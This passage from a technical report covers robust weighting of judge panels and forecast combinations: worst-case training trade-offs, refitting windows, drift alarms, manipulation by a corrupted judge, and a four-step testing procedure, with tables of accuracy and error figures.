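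More data alone would not solve the problem. In one of their examples, the answer is always yes at the first client and equally often yes and no at the second. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both predicts yes with 75 percent probability, however large the samples. Its logarithmic loss is 0.288 at the first client and 0.837 at the second. The worst-case solution predicts yes with 50 percent probability, for a loss of 0.693 at both. This lowers the second client's loss by 0.144 but raises the first's by 0.405.

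The experiments show a similar trade-off in three models. One predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, another predicted text from documents and conversations, and the third classified pictures of clothing. The text model was scored by perplexity, where lower is better.

| Task and domain | Ordinary training | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|
| Income, people with a doctorate (accuracy) | 69.6% | 71.5% |
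| Income, everyone else (accuracy) | 82.2% | 80.2% |
| Text, documents (perplexity) | 97.0 | 86.3 |
| Text, conversations (perplexity) | 62.5 | 78.5 |
| Clothing, shirts (accuracy) | 71.2% | 74.5% |
| Clothing, all three types (accuracy) | 81.8% | 82.3% |

Only 413 of the 32,561 people in the income training data had a doctorate. Worst-case training therefore gained about two points for 1.3 percent of people and lost about two points for everyone else. Using it makes sense only if the share of people with doctorates might rise a great deal, or if the designer values fairness to the smaller group for its own sake. The clothing model improved on shirts without losing accuracy overall, but its results varied by several points between runs.

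The same method can set the weights of a panel. On short answers, judges A, B and C have variances of 1, 4 and 4, and on legal drafts all three have a variance of 4. The result depends on which mixtures the designer allows for:

| Mixtures allowed for | Weights of A, B and C | Error variance if only short answers arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers only | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Up to a third legal drafts | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 |
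| Any share of legal drafts | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Any share of a domain where A's variance is 9 | 0.18, 0.41, 0.41 | 1.37 |

If the set of mixtures is too wide, the designer protects against cases that may never arrive. Allowing for the possibility that every case is a legal draft removes the whole benefit of learning the weights. Allowing for a domain where A does very badly makes the panel worse than a plain average on ordinary cases, because the most accurate judge gets the smallest weight. With the limit of a third, the weights are the same as those from halfway shrinkage or a cap of 1/2, but they come from an explicit assumption about future cases.

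A wide set also makes the results less certain, because the worst domain may have few labelled cases. Mohri and colleagues measure this with a *skewness* term, which is 1 if the new mixture matches the training data. In the income data, allowing for a population made up entirely of people with doctorates raises skewness to 79, which makes one of the main terms in their error bound almost nine times as large. Allowing for at most 10 percent with doctorates raises it only to 1.6. Their algorithm therefore penalizes mixtures far from the training data, but the designer still has to choose the strength of the penalty.

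### Refitting, alarms and fallback rules

A designer can also keep the fitted weights until there is evidence that they have stopped working. In the simplest version, the designer regularly refits them to recent cases. Qian and colleagues simulated this with a series of 150 values whose behaviour changed after the 50th and 100th. They combined six forecasting models and compared the squared error over the last 100 values with that of the simple average.

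| Cases used to set the weights | Regression | Inverse-error weights | AFTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past cases | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Latest 40 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Latest 20 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

When fitted on all past cases, every learned method did worse than the simple average. Using only recent cases removes outdated evidence but leaves less data for estimation. This change improved inverse-error weights and AFTER but made the regression much worse, because it had to estimate six weights from 20 cases. A system that refits often therefore needs a simple weighting method. Qian and colleagues note that structural breaks can be hard to identify in practice, which is a reason to always use short windows rather than wait to detect a change.

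An alarm could still catch large failures quickly. Each week, the designer might check 20 of the panel's results against trusted answers and switch to equal weights if the average squared error is too high. For judges A, B and C, if errors are normally distributed, a threshold of 1.05 sets off the alarm in only 5 percent of checks when nothing has changed. The alarm goes off in more than 99.9 percent of checks if A's variance rises to 9, and in about half if it rises only to 2, where learned and equal weights are equally accurate.

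Even if false alarms switched the panel to equal weights in 5 percent of all weeks, its average error variance in this example would rise only from 0.67 to 0.68. After a real failure of this size, the switch cuts the error variance from 4.22 to 1.89 immediately. The designer can then collect enough answers to refit the weights, which would lower it further to 1.64.

She can detect some changes without trusted answers. Subtracting one judge's score from another's removes the true quality and leaves only the difference between their errors. If A's variance rises to 9, the variance of its difference from B or C rises from 5 to 13, while the variance of the difference between B and C stays at 8. If the errors are independent, A's variance must be (13 + 13 − 8)/2 = 9. But this test can't detect an error that all the judges share, such as all three becoming two points too generous, because their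 differences don't change.

An attacker who controls C may want to trigger the alarm, because the switch to equal weights raises C's weight from a sixth to a third and so doubles the effect of its later false scores. If the attacker shifts C's scores by four points on the checked answers, the expected squared error rises to 1.11, and the alarm goes off slightly more than half of the time. To prevent this, the designer should check each judge's errors separately and remove the judge responsible before returning to equal weights.

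An attacker who controls A can try to avoid the alarm by being honest on the answers they expect the designer to check and lying on the rest. The designer can make this harder by choosing the answers to check at random, after the judges have submitted their scores, though a small sample can still miss rare lies.

A bias that grows slowly, say by a tenth of a point each month, may also escape detection if the designer recalculates the normal error rate from recent weeks. Keeping the original threshold solves this. A could also behave well after an alarm until its weight returns, then lie again, like the attacker who alternates between truth and lies under multiplicative weights. Requiring a longer clean record after each alarm would make this strategy less useful.

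### Testing a panel before use

Ordinary cross-validation, which splits past cases at random, can't reveal most of these failures because the test cases resemble the training cases. A more demanding procedure has four steps:

1. **Hold out whole domains and whole periods.** Fit the weights without any legal drafts, for example, and test them on legal drafts. Random splits hid most of the loss that Bhatti and Vaddina found when they held out whole categories of request. The periods should include at least one major change, since the trained COVID-19 forecasts did well for nine months before they failed for cases.
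2. **Run the equal-weight mean and the median on the same cases.** A learned rule that loses accuracy on a new domain may still be the best option if the new cases are harder for every rule.
3. **Corrupt the most heavily weighted source first.** Add noise, then a constant bias, then rare large lies, and afterwards corrupt pairs of sources together. If the weights update during use, let the source build up a good record before it starts lying.
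4. **Repeat the tests with every safeguard switched on.** This should include attempts to trigger the alarm as well as attempts to avoid it.

The table shows what this procedure would find for judges A, B and C when A is the corrupted source. The figures are mean squared errors, calculated for normally distributed errors.

| Rule | No change | A's variance rises to 9 | A scores six points too high |
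|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 0.67 | 4.22 | 16.67 |
| Learned weights, halfway to equal | 0.75 | 2.75 | 9.75 |
| Equal-weight mean | 1.00 | 1.89 | 5.00 |
| Median | 1.13 | 2.30 | 3.95 |

No rule is best in every column, so the choice depends on how likely each failure is. If the only risk is that A's variance rises to 9, the fully learned weights have the lowest expected error of these four rules when the chance of that is below about 5 percent. The halfway weights are best between 5 and 23 percent, and the equal-weight mean is best above that. The median is worth using only if a large bias or a deliberate lie is a serious possibility.
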